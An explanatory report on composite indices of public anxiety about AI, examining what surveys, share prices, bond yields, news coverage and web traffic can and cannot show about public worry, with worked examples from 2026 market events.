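# Composite Indices of Public Anxiety about AI: What They Measure and What They Cannot Show

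## What an index of public anxiety about AI is meant to measure

A composite index of public anxiety about AI is a single number that estimates how worried people are about artificial intelligence without asking them. Its builder takes several easily observed signals, such as share prices, forum posts, the prices of bets on future events and visits to Wikipedia articles, puts them on a common scale, weights them and adds them up. Finance has had similar indices of investor mood for decades. A newsroom, a ministry or a campaign group might want an AI version that gives a new figure every week.

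Surveys are the obvious way to get that figure, but most are infrequent. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives one reading a year for the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life: 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023, and 52% again in June 2026. Public concern could rise and fall between two of those readings, and the series would not show it.

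Public anxiety is hard to observe directly, so researchers use proxies, which are easier to observe and stand in for it. A composite index combines several proxies. Its validity is how well it tracks what its maker says it measures, which is separate from how precise or fast it is. For example, a bathroom scale can measure weight precisely but is a poor measure of height, even though taller people weigh more on average.

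### Attention, tone, expectation and anxiety

Vendors often use the word "sentiment" to cover several things that need separate names. Attention is how much people look at, search for or talk about a subject, whatever they feel about it. Tone is how positive or negative a person or program rates a text. Expectation is how likely someone thinks an outcome is. Public anxiety, which the index is meant to measure, is how widely and how strongly the members of a stated population worry about AI.

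Page views measure attention, but people can pay attention without worrying. A student with an essay due on extinction risk, for example, might open a dozen Wikipedia articles about human extinction and feel no anxiety. A larger problem is that more attention may go with more worry in some comparisons and less in others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, asked people how much they had heard about AI and what effect they expected it to have on the country over ten years. Among adults who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had heard at least a moderate amount about it and 54% expected a negative impact, compared with 91% and 29% of heavy users. The pattern reverses by age. Among those under 30, 89% had heard at least a moderate amount and 47% expected a negative impact, compared with 69% and 30%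 of those aged 65 and over. Someone building an index on the assumption that more attention means more worry would therefore be right about age and wrong about use. These are differences between groups at one moment, so a nationwide surge in attention might still accompany a surge in worry, but that would need to be shown.

Text about AI can also be negative without expressing worry. A forum user who curses a chatbot for mangling a spreadsheet writes strongly negative text because he is annoyed rather than afraid.

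Expectation is harder to keep separate from anxiety, because a high probability of disaster seems as if it ought to be frightening. People who discuss AI risk often state a P(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A forecaster may hold a P(doom) of 20% for years without feeling anything in particular about it. Some of the public also combine a substantial estimate with little worry. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15% for the adult population, with about 1% the most common answer. It also estimated that 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Since half the adults gave 15% or more and at most 32% worried more than a little, at least roughly 18%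 gave 15% or more while worrying a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not understand what their stated probabilities imply. When it asked about 5,600 adults the worry question in early 2025, worry had grown, but 56% still chose one of the two lowest answers.

An index of online behaviour can miss people whose anxiety about AI makes them avoid the subject. They mute the word, skip the articles and search for nothing, so their anxiety lowers page views. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) summarise a model from health communication that describes this behaviour. In the model, people who see a serious threat and no way of coping become afraid and avoid the matter, while people who see the threat and think they can cope look for information and do not become afraid. If the model is right, a good part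 of the traffic comes from people who are not afraid. Kieslich and colleagues add that tests of the model have found no clear proof of it, so anyone building an index has to allow for the possibility of worried avoiders without knowing how many there might be.

How strongly people feel anxious about AI matters as well as how many do. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". A headline about anxiety could use any of the three figures, and the largest is more than twice the smallest.

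### Perceived threat and felt fear

Psychologists face this difficulty even when they can ask people directly. Liang and Lee used a US survey of many kinds of fear to build a scale that added up answers about autonomous robots, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence in general, and people who trust AI to do work. About a quarter of Americans scored as having heightened fear. Kieslich and colleagues objected that the four items concern different things and skip the judgment of threat that comes before fear. On the theory of emotion they adopt, people feel fear when they judge that something threatens their goals and doubt that they can cope, so perceived threat is necessary for fear but not sufficient. For example, someone whose loan application goes to an AI system works out what a refusal would do to her, which may or may not make her afraid. She is probably not afraid of the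 computer itself.

The Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale measures perceived threat with twelve statements, three for each of four things an AI system might do: recognise something, predict it, recommend an action, or decide. The researcher fills gaps in the statements with a domain, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how threatening they would find a system that, for example, recommends a medical treatment. "Perceiving" and "identifying" were originally separate functions, but the team merged them because participants in a pre-test of 304 people could not tell them apart.

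For the main test, in autumn 2019, the team randomly assigned each of 891 members of a German online panel to one of three domains: loans, job recruitment or medical treatment. The panel members also rated how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt. The four functions formed distinct but related factors, and answers to the items within each were consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.80 to 0.92). Respondents found autonomous decisions the most threatening in every domain, with item averages between 3.6 and 4.4. They rated an AI system that only detects or identifies a disease at about 1.9 on average.

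Perceived threat predicted fear, and Kieslich and colleagues call the effect small, with a standardised coefficient between about 0.13 and 0.20. That slightly understates the effect, because each coefficient covers only one of the four functions. The four correlate strongly and their coefficients add, so a person who sees threat in all of them would report rather more fear than one coefficient alone would predict. The levels are less trustworthy than the structure, since 82% of the panel had the highest German school-leaving certificate. Fear was also harder to measure than threat, because its items did not work the same way across the three domains.

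An index builder who uses share prices or page views to measure fear has to infer perceived threat from the signal, then infer fear from perceived threat. Perceived threat and fear are weakly related even in a questionnaire designed to find the link between them.

### Worried about what, and which public

The German respondents were much more relaxed about medical AI than about recruitment software, and anxiety also varies with every other way of dividing the subject. "Anxiety about AI" can mean fear for one's own job or for the economy, or fear of misuse by criminals or governments, of machines that escape human control, or of extinction. US adults' answers in 2026 vary with which of these fears the question is about.

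| Object | Answer | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the United States | AI will reduce them | 64% | YouGov, March–April |
| Jobs in the respondent's own industry (employed people) | AI will reduce them | 41% | YouGov, March–April |
| The respondent's own job, hours or pay (employed people) | Very or somewhat concerned | 36% | YouGov, March–April |
| Personal privacy and data security | AI's impact over ten years will be negative | 69% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
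| Children's safety online | AI's impact over ten years will be negative | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Medical research | AI's impact over ten years will be negative | 16% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March |

Only the row on the respondent's own job measures worry. The others measure expectations, as published polls often do, and people who read only the headline can easily miss the difference. Even so, the drop from 64% when the question is about the country to 36% when it is about the respondent is too large to disregard.

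Standard psychological scales show the same split. On a seven-point AI Anxiety Scale, the students in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) averaged 3.09 for anxiety about learning to use AI and 4.07 for anxiety about job replacement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest power to mobilise people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. What moves people to act may differ from what frightens them, but the result is still relevant to anyone building an index from search terms about extinction. Voters also group the dangers differently from specialists. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked separately about the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. US registered voters thought the risks considerably more likely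 than AI experts did, and tended to group AI cyberattacks and the collapse of reliable information with economic harms such as a financial meltdown.

Averaging across concerns hides which ones people are anxious about. Clearer Thinking asked participants about 16 concerns and used each person's average as their overall level of concern. The median was 2.63 out of 4. Someone who is terrified of extinction but unconcerned about everything else can get the same score as someone mildly worried about all 16. The mix of concerns can also change from year to year while the average stays the same.

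An index of public anxiety also depends on whose views it includes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Part of the gap may come from small changes in the wording and answer format, and from the two years between the surveys, but people who attend an event about existential risk are self-selected, as are people who post about it on a forum.

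Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019. They separated what respondents expected AI to do to society from how respondents felt about it, and sorted the open answers about feelings into the four themes in the title. The "Worrying" theme was more common in some countries than in others.

Each signal in a composite index reflects a different population. Share prices reflect the views of people who trade shares, weighted by how much money they trade. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, reflect the views of an even smaller group of traders. Forum posts come only from members who choose to post, and English Wikipedia has readers all over the world. Most readers take "public" to mean the adults of one country, and none of these groups fits that description.

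### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

The idea of inferring public feeling about AI from traces such as news articles is about a decade old. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found a little over 8,000 and paid three crowd workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs, military uses and loss of control.

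Fast and Horvitz's study was careful for its time, and more careful about concepts than many later dashboards. They measured the volume of coverage separately from its attitude, and both separately from particular fears. They also pointed out that ordinary sentiment analysis, which scores positive and negative language, does not capture optimism or pessimism about the future. Some of the coding was rougher. Workers agreed 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. The study counted a specific concern as present if even one worker marked it, because in a check on the military category, requiring two workers would have missed 41% of the true cases.

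Coverage of AI climbed steeply from 2009. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its low level in the 1980s, but the entire collection contained only 231 such mentions.

A newspaper's coverage of AI reflects what its editors chose to print, though Fast and Horvitz called the newspaper they studied "a proxy for public opinion and engagement". Reporters write about AI when a company launches a product or a famous physicist gives a warning, but readers may not care about either. To check the wider public, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to detect talk of losing control of AI, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise. This does not settle whether the newspaper tracks public opinion, because Reddit users read the news and the two proxies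 would be expected to agree. There was little else to compare with at the time because, as they noted, polls on AI were recent and had not been repeated over the years.

It is still hard to say how far the coverage misled. In Pew's first reading, in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited people by two to one, the reverse of the newspaper's balance. But the newspaper data stop five years before that, and Kelley and colleagues cite a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% of Americans expected AI to improve their lives. The public may have agreed with the *New York Times* in 2016 and changed its mind later, but we can't tell from an archive of articles.

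### What existing indices contain

Several measures have names close to "index of AI anxiety". The "AI Anxiety Index" from Finder, a comparison website, is a survey result. Laycock reports that Finder commissioned a poll of 2,033 US adults in October 2023, which found that 55% of workers were at least slightly concerned about losing their job to AI. The index uses no proxies and covers only this one worry. The 55% also depends on the threshold chosen, since only 24% were very or extremely concerned. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a "fear gauge" that compares countries and is also based on what consumers say about AI as a threat.

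Other products also work without surveying the public, but they aim to measure something other than anxiety. The forecasting site Metaculus runs an AI Diffusion Index and an index of readiness for artificial general intelligence by 2030. Both are built from forecasters' answers, so they measure what forecasters expect. In *AI Ate the Future*, Poleg tracks the artificial intelligence article's share of views across twenty Wikipedia pages on future-related topics. That share rose from 28.4% in 2019 to 41.0% in 2025, and Poleg correctly presents it as a measure of attention. Related products include SentiSense's AI Sentiment index and a search-based study by Cybernews and nexos.ai.

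The index most similar in construction comes from cryptocurrency. AltIndex's *Crypto Market Enters Fear Territory* describes a fear-and-greed score that combines market movements, the tone of posts on Reddit and other sites, Wikipedia page views and Google searches. It concerns the anxiety of crypto holders, who have money at stake and watch prices all day. It is unclear how well the same method would work for a whole population's anxiety about a technology.

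### The case for proxies

The best argument for measuring anxiety through searches comes from finance. In *The Sum of All FEARS*, Da, Engelberg and Gao (2013) built a daily index of economic worry from the Google searches of American households. They argued that search data are available daily, while surveys of economic mood come out monthly or quarterly, and that searches "reveal attitudes rather than inquire about them". Someone who fears for their job has more reason to search for "find a job" than to tell an interviewer about the fear.

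Between 2004 and 2011, monthly search volume for "recession", with the sign reversed, had a correlation of 0.858 with the University of Michigan's survey of consumer sentiment. That period includes the crash of 2008, and two series that make one very large move together will correlate highly almost regardless of what else they do. In a stricter test, changes in search volume also predicted the next month's change in the survey, with a t-value of 2.56, which is respectable but not overwhelming. Searches for "recession" therefore worked as a proxy for sentiment in the United States. Searches for "artificial intelligence" are harder to interpret, because people may look up AI out of hope, while hardly anyone hopes for a recession.

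Da and colleagues were less kind to market prices, which they described as the outcome of many economic forces besides sentiment.

The other strong argument, and perhaps the stronger one, is that archives preserve evidence from the past. Nobody can now survey the Americans of 1988 about AI, but that year's newspapers still exist, as do years of old searches, posts and prices. Interviewers can't influence these records, respondents can't adjust their answers to please, and a small team can afford to use them.

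The premise that surveys must be slow has weakened, though. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), which has results up to May 2026, describes an automated system that gives the same short questionnaire to 11 new American respondents every day. It pays each of them 30 cents, for a daily total of a little over three dollars before platform fees. In just over two years the system produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. Average support for further AI development, on a scale from −3 to +3, fell from 0.99 in the first thirty readings to 0.46 in the last thirty, and Jones could date the turn to April 2025, give or take a few weeks.

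This survey produces results as quickly as a proxy and costs less than many people spend on coffee. However, it measures support for AI development, which is different from anxiety about it. One respondent "somewhat" agreed that AI development should continue while worrying that it would leave most people working for less or out of a job. The survey reaches eleven people a day, or 77 a week, which gives a weekly margin of error of about eleven percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Pew's concerned share has moved by two points at most since 2023, and a weekly survey on this budget would miss a shift of that size. Anyone publishing a weekly composite that swings from week to week would have to explain what it is measuring when the yearly readings barely move. The swings could be real alarm that comes and goes within weeks, which a good proxy would be valuable for detecting, but they could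 equally reflect changes in the news.

No established index of AI anxiety appears to combine share prices, forum posts, prediction markets and Wikipedia traffic, so the four-signal composite is a design with no track record. By the definitions above, Wikipedia traffic measures attention, forum posts mostly show tone, and share prices and prediction markets give some evidence of what traders expect. None of the four measures worry directly, so the builder has to infer it.

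## Share prices as a signal of fear

Share prices are the fastest of the four signals. Exchanges publish them throughout the trading day, and anyone can download them. Traders lose money when they misjudge a share, so they have more reason to be careful than poll respondents do. Prices also depend on what investors expect many years ahead. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, said that shareholders wait an average of ten or twenty years for the payments they are buying. If investors became convinced that AI would ruin an industry in 2035, its shares should fall now.

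An index builder who uses share prices to measure fear of AI has to decide which shares to include and whether a fall or a rise counts as fear. Neither choice is obvious, so a fall in AI-related shares does not necessarily show a rise in fear of AI.

### What a share price contains

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future profits. What a buyer will pay depends on how large she expects the profits to be and on her discount rate, the yearly return she requires for waiting. The discount rate is the interest she could earn safely elsewhere plus a risk premium, the extra return she demands because the profits might disappoint. In the simplest textbook case, where dividends grow at a steady rate for ever:

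price = next year's dividend ÷ (safe interest rate + risk premium − growth rate)

If a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, its dividends grow at 2% a year, the safe interest rate is 2% and the risk premium is 5%, the share is worth 5 ÷ (0.02 + 0.05 − 0.02), or $100. If investors decide that AI will slow the company's growth to 1.5%, the price falls to about $91. It falls by the same amount if they expect the same profits but become more nervous and want a premium of 5.5%, or if the safe rate has a lasting rise of half a point. Only the higher premium resembles fear, and the price alone is not enough to tell which of the three changed.

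*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies government bonds rather than shares because a bond's payments are fixed in advance, and its price therefore mostly reflects how investors value money in the future.

Share prices reflect only the views of people who trade, however frightened everyone else is. More of the public trades than before, though. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that individual investors made a record $5.4 trillion of trades in shares and funds in 2025, many of them on phone apps, so some of the public's mood probably reaches prices. But individual investors also trade on what they think a share will earn, or on what someone else will soon pay for it, so a father who worries about what AI will do to his children can still buy Nvidia shares.

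### Why fear of AI can move prices either way

Suppose an AI company releases a model that is much better at programming than anyone expected. Shares in chipmakers rise because AI companies will want more chips. Shares in software firms fall because their customers may soon write their own programs. A programmer who reads the news is frightened. An anxiety index based on chipmakers' shares would show less anxiety, and one based on software firms' shares would show more. In a broad market index, the two movements might cancel out.

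The software half of this example has already happened. Lichtenberg reports that software companies lost about $2 trillion in value early in 2026, after new capabilities in Anthropic's Claude models made their products look replaceable. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) presents exploratory event studies of announcements about AI agents and describes the repricing as uneven across companies.

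Even an AI company's share price could rise or fall as very powerful AI becomes more likely. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, asked whether share prices could show when investors expect "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They concluded that share prices are a poor guide. AI that wipes out humanity would make every share worthless. If the technology turns out well, its maker may still not keep the profits, because it has promised to cap them or because a government takes them. The first company to build it may also not be listed on an exchange.

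Their last reason concerns the discount rate. In the standard model they use, the safe interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. If dividends grow as fast as consumption and there is no risk premium, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its dividend. With ρ at 1% and σ at 0.5, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 3% and a price of 50 times the dividend. Growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5% and a price of only 33 times the dividend, although every company will now earn more. If σ is above 1, the same good news raises prices. Economists disagree about σ, and one estimate that Chow and colleagues cite is as low as 0.1. (One sentence in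 their 2023 draft states this condition the wrong way round, but their formula and their example agree with the calculation here.)

Fear may even raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and preface and had AI agents write the rest. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple. Because AI shares pay most when the household is poorest, it will pay extra for them. If the chance of such a leap is 1% a year, AI shares have roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares.

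In this model, people who become more afraid of losing their livelihoods bid up AI shares as insurance. Adding a chance of extinction narrows the gap between AI shares and other shares, because investors can't benefit from the insurance if they are dead. Chen's figures are assumptions rather than estimates, and the size of the effect in real markets is unknown. But if buying AI shares for this reason is at all common, a rising AI share price is weak evidence that the public is calm.

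### How an event study works

To find out whether a piece of news moved a share, researchers use an event study. They compare the share's actual return on the day with the return they would have predicted from the movement of the whole market. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market and α is its usual daily drift. Researchers estimate both from earlier daily returns, often over about a year ending shortly before the event.

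American Express makes a convenient example. On Monday 23 February 2026 its shares fell 7.2%, while the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell 1.0%. Suppose the earlier data gave a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. The predicted return is then 1.2 × −1.0%, or −1.2%, and the abnormal return is −7.2% − (−1.2%), or −6.0%. Suppose also that the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The fall was four times that size, so ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation. (The two returns are real, but the β, the α and the standard deviation are made up for the example.)

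The method has limits as a measure of anxiety. It shows that something unusual happened to American Express on that Monday, but the 6.0% would also include the effect of any other news about the company that day. If fear of AI pulled the entire market down, subtracting the market's return removes that part of the effect. Companies in one industry also tend to fall together, so five falling payment companies are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

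If news leaks early or investors take time to respond to it, researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days. A longer window includes more of the reaction but also more unrelated news.

### The Citrini scenario and the fall of 23 February 2026

The weekend before American Express shares fell, a small firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini presented it as a scenario, not a forecast, and it spread very widely online. In the scenario, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Companies produce more than ever, but people without salaries can't buy the output. Formerly reliable borrowers lose their incomes, which endangers the mortgage market.

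The Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7%, that day. The drop in points made a more striking headline than the percentage. The Dow fell further than the S&P 500 partly because it averages only thirty share prices, which gives expensive shares more weight, and two of its members, IBM and American Express, fell sharply.

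The table gives falls that Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) and the market report *Stock Market Update* list for that day, and two sectors that rose. The last column is a rough abnormal return, which assumes each share normally moves one for one with the S&P 500.

| Share or sector | Business | Change | Change relative to the S&P 500 (percentage points) |
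|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Computing | −13.4% | −12.4 |
| CrowdStrike | Computer security | −9.9% | −8.9 |
| KKR | Private equity | −8.9% | −7.9 |
| Capital One | Banking and credit cards | −8.8% | −7.8 |
| American Express | Payments | −7.2% | −6.2 |
| C.H. Robinson | Freight and delivery | −6.8% | −5.8 |
| Mastercard | Payments | −5.8% | −4.8 |
| Visa | Payments | −4.5% | −3.5 |
| Health care | Sector of the S&P 500 | +1.2% | +2.2 |
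| Consumer staples | Sector of the S&P 500 | +1.5% | +2.5 |

Many commentators blamed the essay, but the fall had other possible causes. On the Saturday, President Trump had announced temporary tariffs of 15% on imports, up from the 10% he had announced the day before. Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* lists both the tariffs and worries about companies that AI might harm as causes. IBM also had a separate problem, because Anthropic had announced that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language at the core of part of IBM's business. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* notes that IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000.

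The selling had also begun before the essay. Choe (2026) reports in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that on 12 February investors dumped shares in companies that AI was expected to hurt. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% that day, more than it did after Citrini's essay, and the advertising-software company AppLovin lost nearly a fifth of its value.

Tariffs can explain why the whole market fell, but they don't explain as well why some shares fell more than others. Visa doesn't import anything, although it would lose some business if shoppers spent less. The losses fit the essay's scenario better. According to Interactive Brokers, a brokerage firm, that scenario has AI agents disrupting software firms first and then payment and delivery companies such as Visa, Mastercard and DoorDash. Worry about AI was probably the main reason some companies fell more than others, while tariffs contributed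 to the fall in the whole market. It is hard to say how much of that worry came from the essay, since investors had already been selling shares in the same kind of company for weeks.

Several economists thought the story made no sense. Tyler Cowen objected that if AI produces vast quantities of goods and its owners earn billions from selling them, somebody must be able to afford them. Halperin similarly argued that income has to equal output. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on economic data. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio play that led some Americans to believe Martians had landed. If the critics are right, some investors sold because they believed a bad argument. Others may have sold only because they expected those investors to sell, and they need not have feared AI at all.

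The episode provides good evidence that investors feared for the profits of particular companies. That is different from public fear of AI, even though the essay was about mass unemployment, which many people worry about. Visa's shareholders lose money if AI agents find a way around card fees, but shoppers might welcome the savings. Fear for jobs can even rise while fear for profits falls, since a company that replaces half its staff with cheap software may become more profitable. No share price reliably falls when parents worry more about their children's safety online, a common concern in the Annenberg survey.

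Falling share prices in software or payments could still plausibly indicate rising anxiety among the people who work in those industries, because they read the same news as investors. An index builder could test this by surveying those workers repeatedly, but the result would apply only to a few industries.

A fall later the same week is even harder to interpret. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported record results, but its shares dropped 5.46% on Thursday. *U.S. stocks are being battered by 'AI derangement syndrome'* (Edwards, 2026) attributes the drop to investors who had become nervous of anything linked to AI. Yet an average that counts every S&P 500 company equally was up 6.7% for the year at the time, so the nervousness did not extend to American companies in general. A fall in Nvidia's shares could mean that investors expect AI to do too much damage or that they expect it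 to earn too little. Someone who fears AI would be alarmed only by the first and might be relieved by the second.

### Anthropic's flotation

Investors can be enthusiastic about AI companies while the public is worried about AI. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. On 19 November, Anthropic went public in the largest flotation on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. This valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. According to Fortune, the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by 4 December.

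An index that treated rising AI share prices as a sign of calm would have shown public anxiety falling on 19 November, rising sharply a few days later, and falling to a new low by early December. The mood of a whole country probably made none of these shifts.

The poll and the flotation do not contradict each other. People who expect AI to replace a great many workers have good reason to expect its makers to earn a great deal, and some of them may have bought the shares. One poll and one share sale cannot show whether anxiety and prices change together over time, but they do show that a high price is not a reliable sign that the public is at ease.

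The flotation also makes readings harder to compare over time. In February Anthropic's products were already moving the shares of IBM and the software companies, but Anthropic itself had no share price, the gap that Chow and colleagues warned about in 2023. A basket of AI companies that adds Anthropic in November measures something different from October's basket. An index builder who changes the list has to recalculate the old readings or mark the break in the series.

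### Extinction and interest rates

The most extreme fear about AI is the hardest to find in share prices. Suppose a trader is convinced that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. She could bet against the market by selling borrowed shares and planning to buy them back later at a lower price. But if she is right, nobody will be alive to pay her or to spend the money. Prediction market contracts on extinction have the same problem.

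Andrews and Farboodi put this more formally. The price of any asset is the average of its possible payments, each weighted by how much investors would value the money in that situation. Payments after extinction have zero weight, so a rise in the probability of extinction lowers the value of all future payments due on the same date by the same proportion. Their relative prices do not change. An event study, which compares AI shares with other shares, would therefore not detect the rise.

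Chow and colleagues reply that the risk of extinction should still raise interest rates, because it makes assets that pay in the future less attractive relative to spending money now. At an interest rate of 2%, a safe bond that pays $100 in a year costs $98.04. If buyers believe there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they will pay only 99% of that, or $97.06, which raises the interest rate to just over 3%. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. An expected boom also raises rates, since people who expect to be rich save less. In Chow and colleagues' benchmark case, growth of 30% a year would push the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to 31%.

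Real rates are far below that. On 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which Halperin described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He concludes that market prices do not reflect strong confidence that an economic explosion will happen in the next couple of decades.

The argument works much better for explosive growth than for extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that US adults in 2023 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 26% on average, or about 0.4% a year when spread evenly over the remaining 77 years. If every investor had held this view and acted on it, real interest rates would have been about 0.4 percentage points higher. By Halperin's estimate, long-term rates have risen by three to four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. An effect of 0.4 points would be very hard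 to detect among movements of that size.

Some evidence supports the theory. In data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were, on average, about half a percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of expected growth. But expected growth never explained more than 27% of the variation in rates and usually explained far less. Their evidence on mortality comes mostly from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people were responding to a well-understood personal risk of death, and people may respond less to a disputed risk to everybody.

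A worse problem for an index of anxiety is that hope of enormous wealth and fear of extinction both push interest rates up, so a rise in rates could not show whether people were frightened or delighted.

Andrews and Farboodi tested how interest rates respond to AI news. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked the yields (in effect, the interest rates) on US government bonds for 30 trading days before and after each one. Yields fell after the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

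To see whether chance could produce such a drop, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on either side, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With the 30-day window the figure was 13%, which is not convincing. They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI closer or further away. The drop was concentrated in the 17 releases that had brought the date closer. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates, so anyone watching only share prices would have missed the reaction.

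The drop is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, it would mean that the average release lowered the consumption growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these effects look surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

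One explanation comes from a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds may end up with less to spend. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so good news about AI should lower yields. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this argument.

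The finding also depends on which models are in the sample. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 23 releases of "open" models, which anyone can download, and 24 of "closed" models, which their makers keep to themselves. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, so the effect across all 47 was close to zero. Because the technology is much the same in both kinds of model, Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from it, though the release dates might also coincide with other news.

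Researchers thus disagree about what a falling yield says about AI, and government bonds are simpler to interpret than shares.

### AI risk in the financial news

Investors might also demand a higher return for owning shares that are sensitive to bad news about AI, in which case economists say that the market "prices" the risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested for this using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Such articles rose from 0.31% to 7.70% of the newspaper's output over the decade.

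Shen used a program to sort the articles into 18 recurring topics, kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk, and matched them to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. Four categories had enough coverage for a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. Shen estimated how strongly each share's price responded to unexpected changes in each measure, then tested whether the more responsive shares earned higher returns on average.

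Only the misinformation category showed a reliable effect. Shares that did well when misinformation news rose earned about 0.5% a month more than those that did badly, after adjustment for the usual risk factors, and the result held in all 30 versions of the main statistical test. The category that includes job losses showed no reliable effect. The category for unsafe or failing AI systems, where one might look for fear of losing control of AI, produced no measure.

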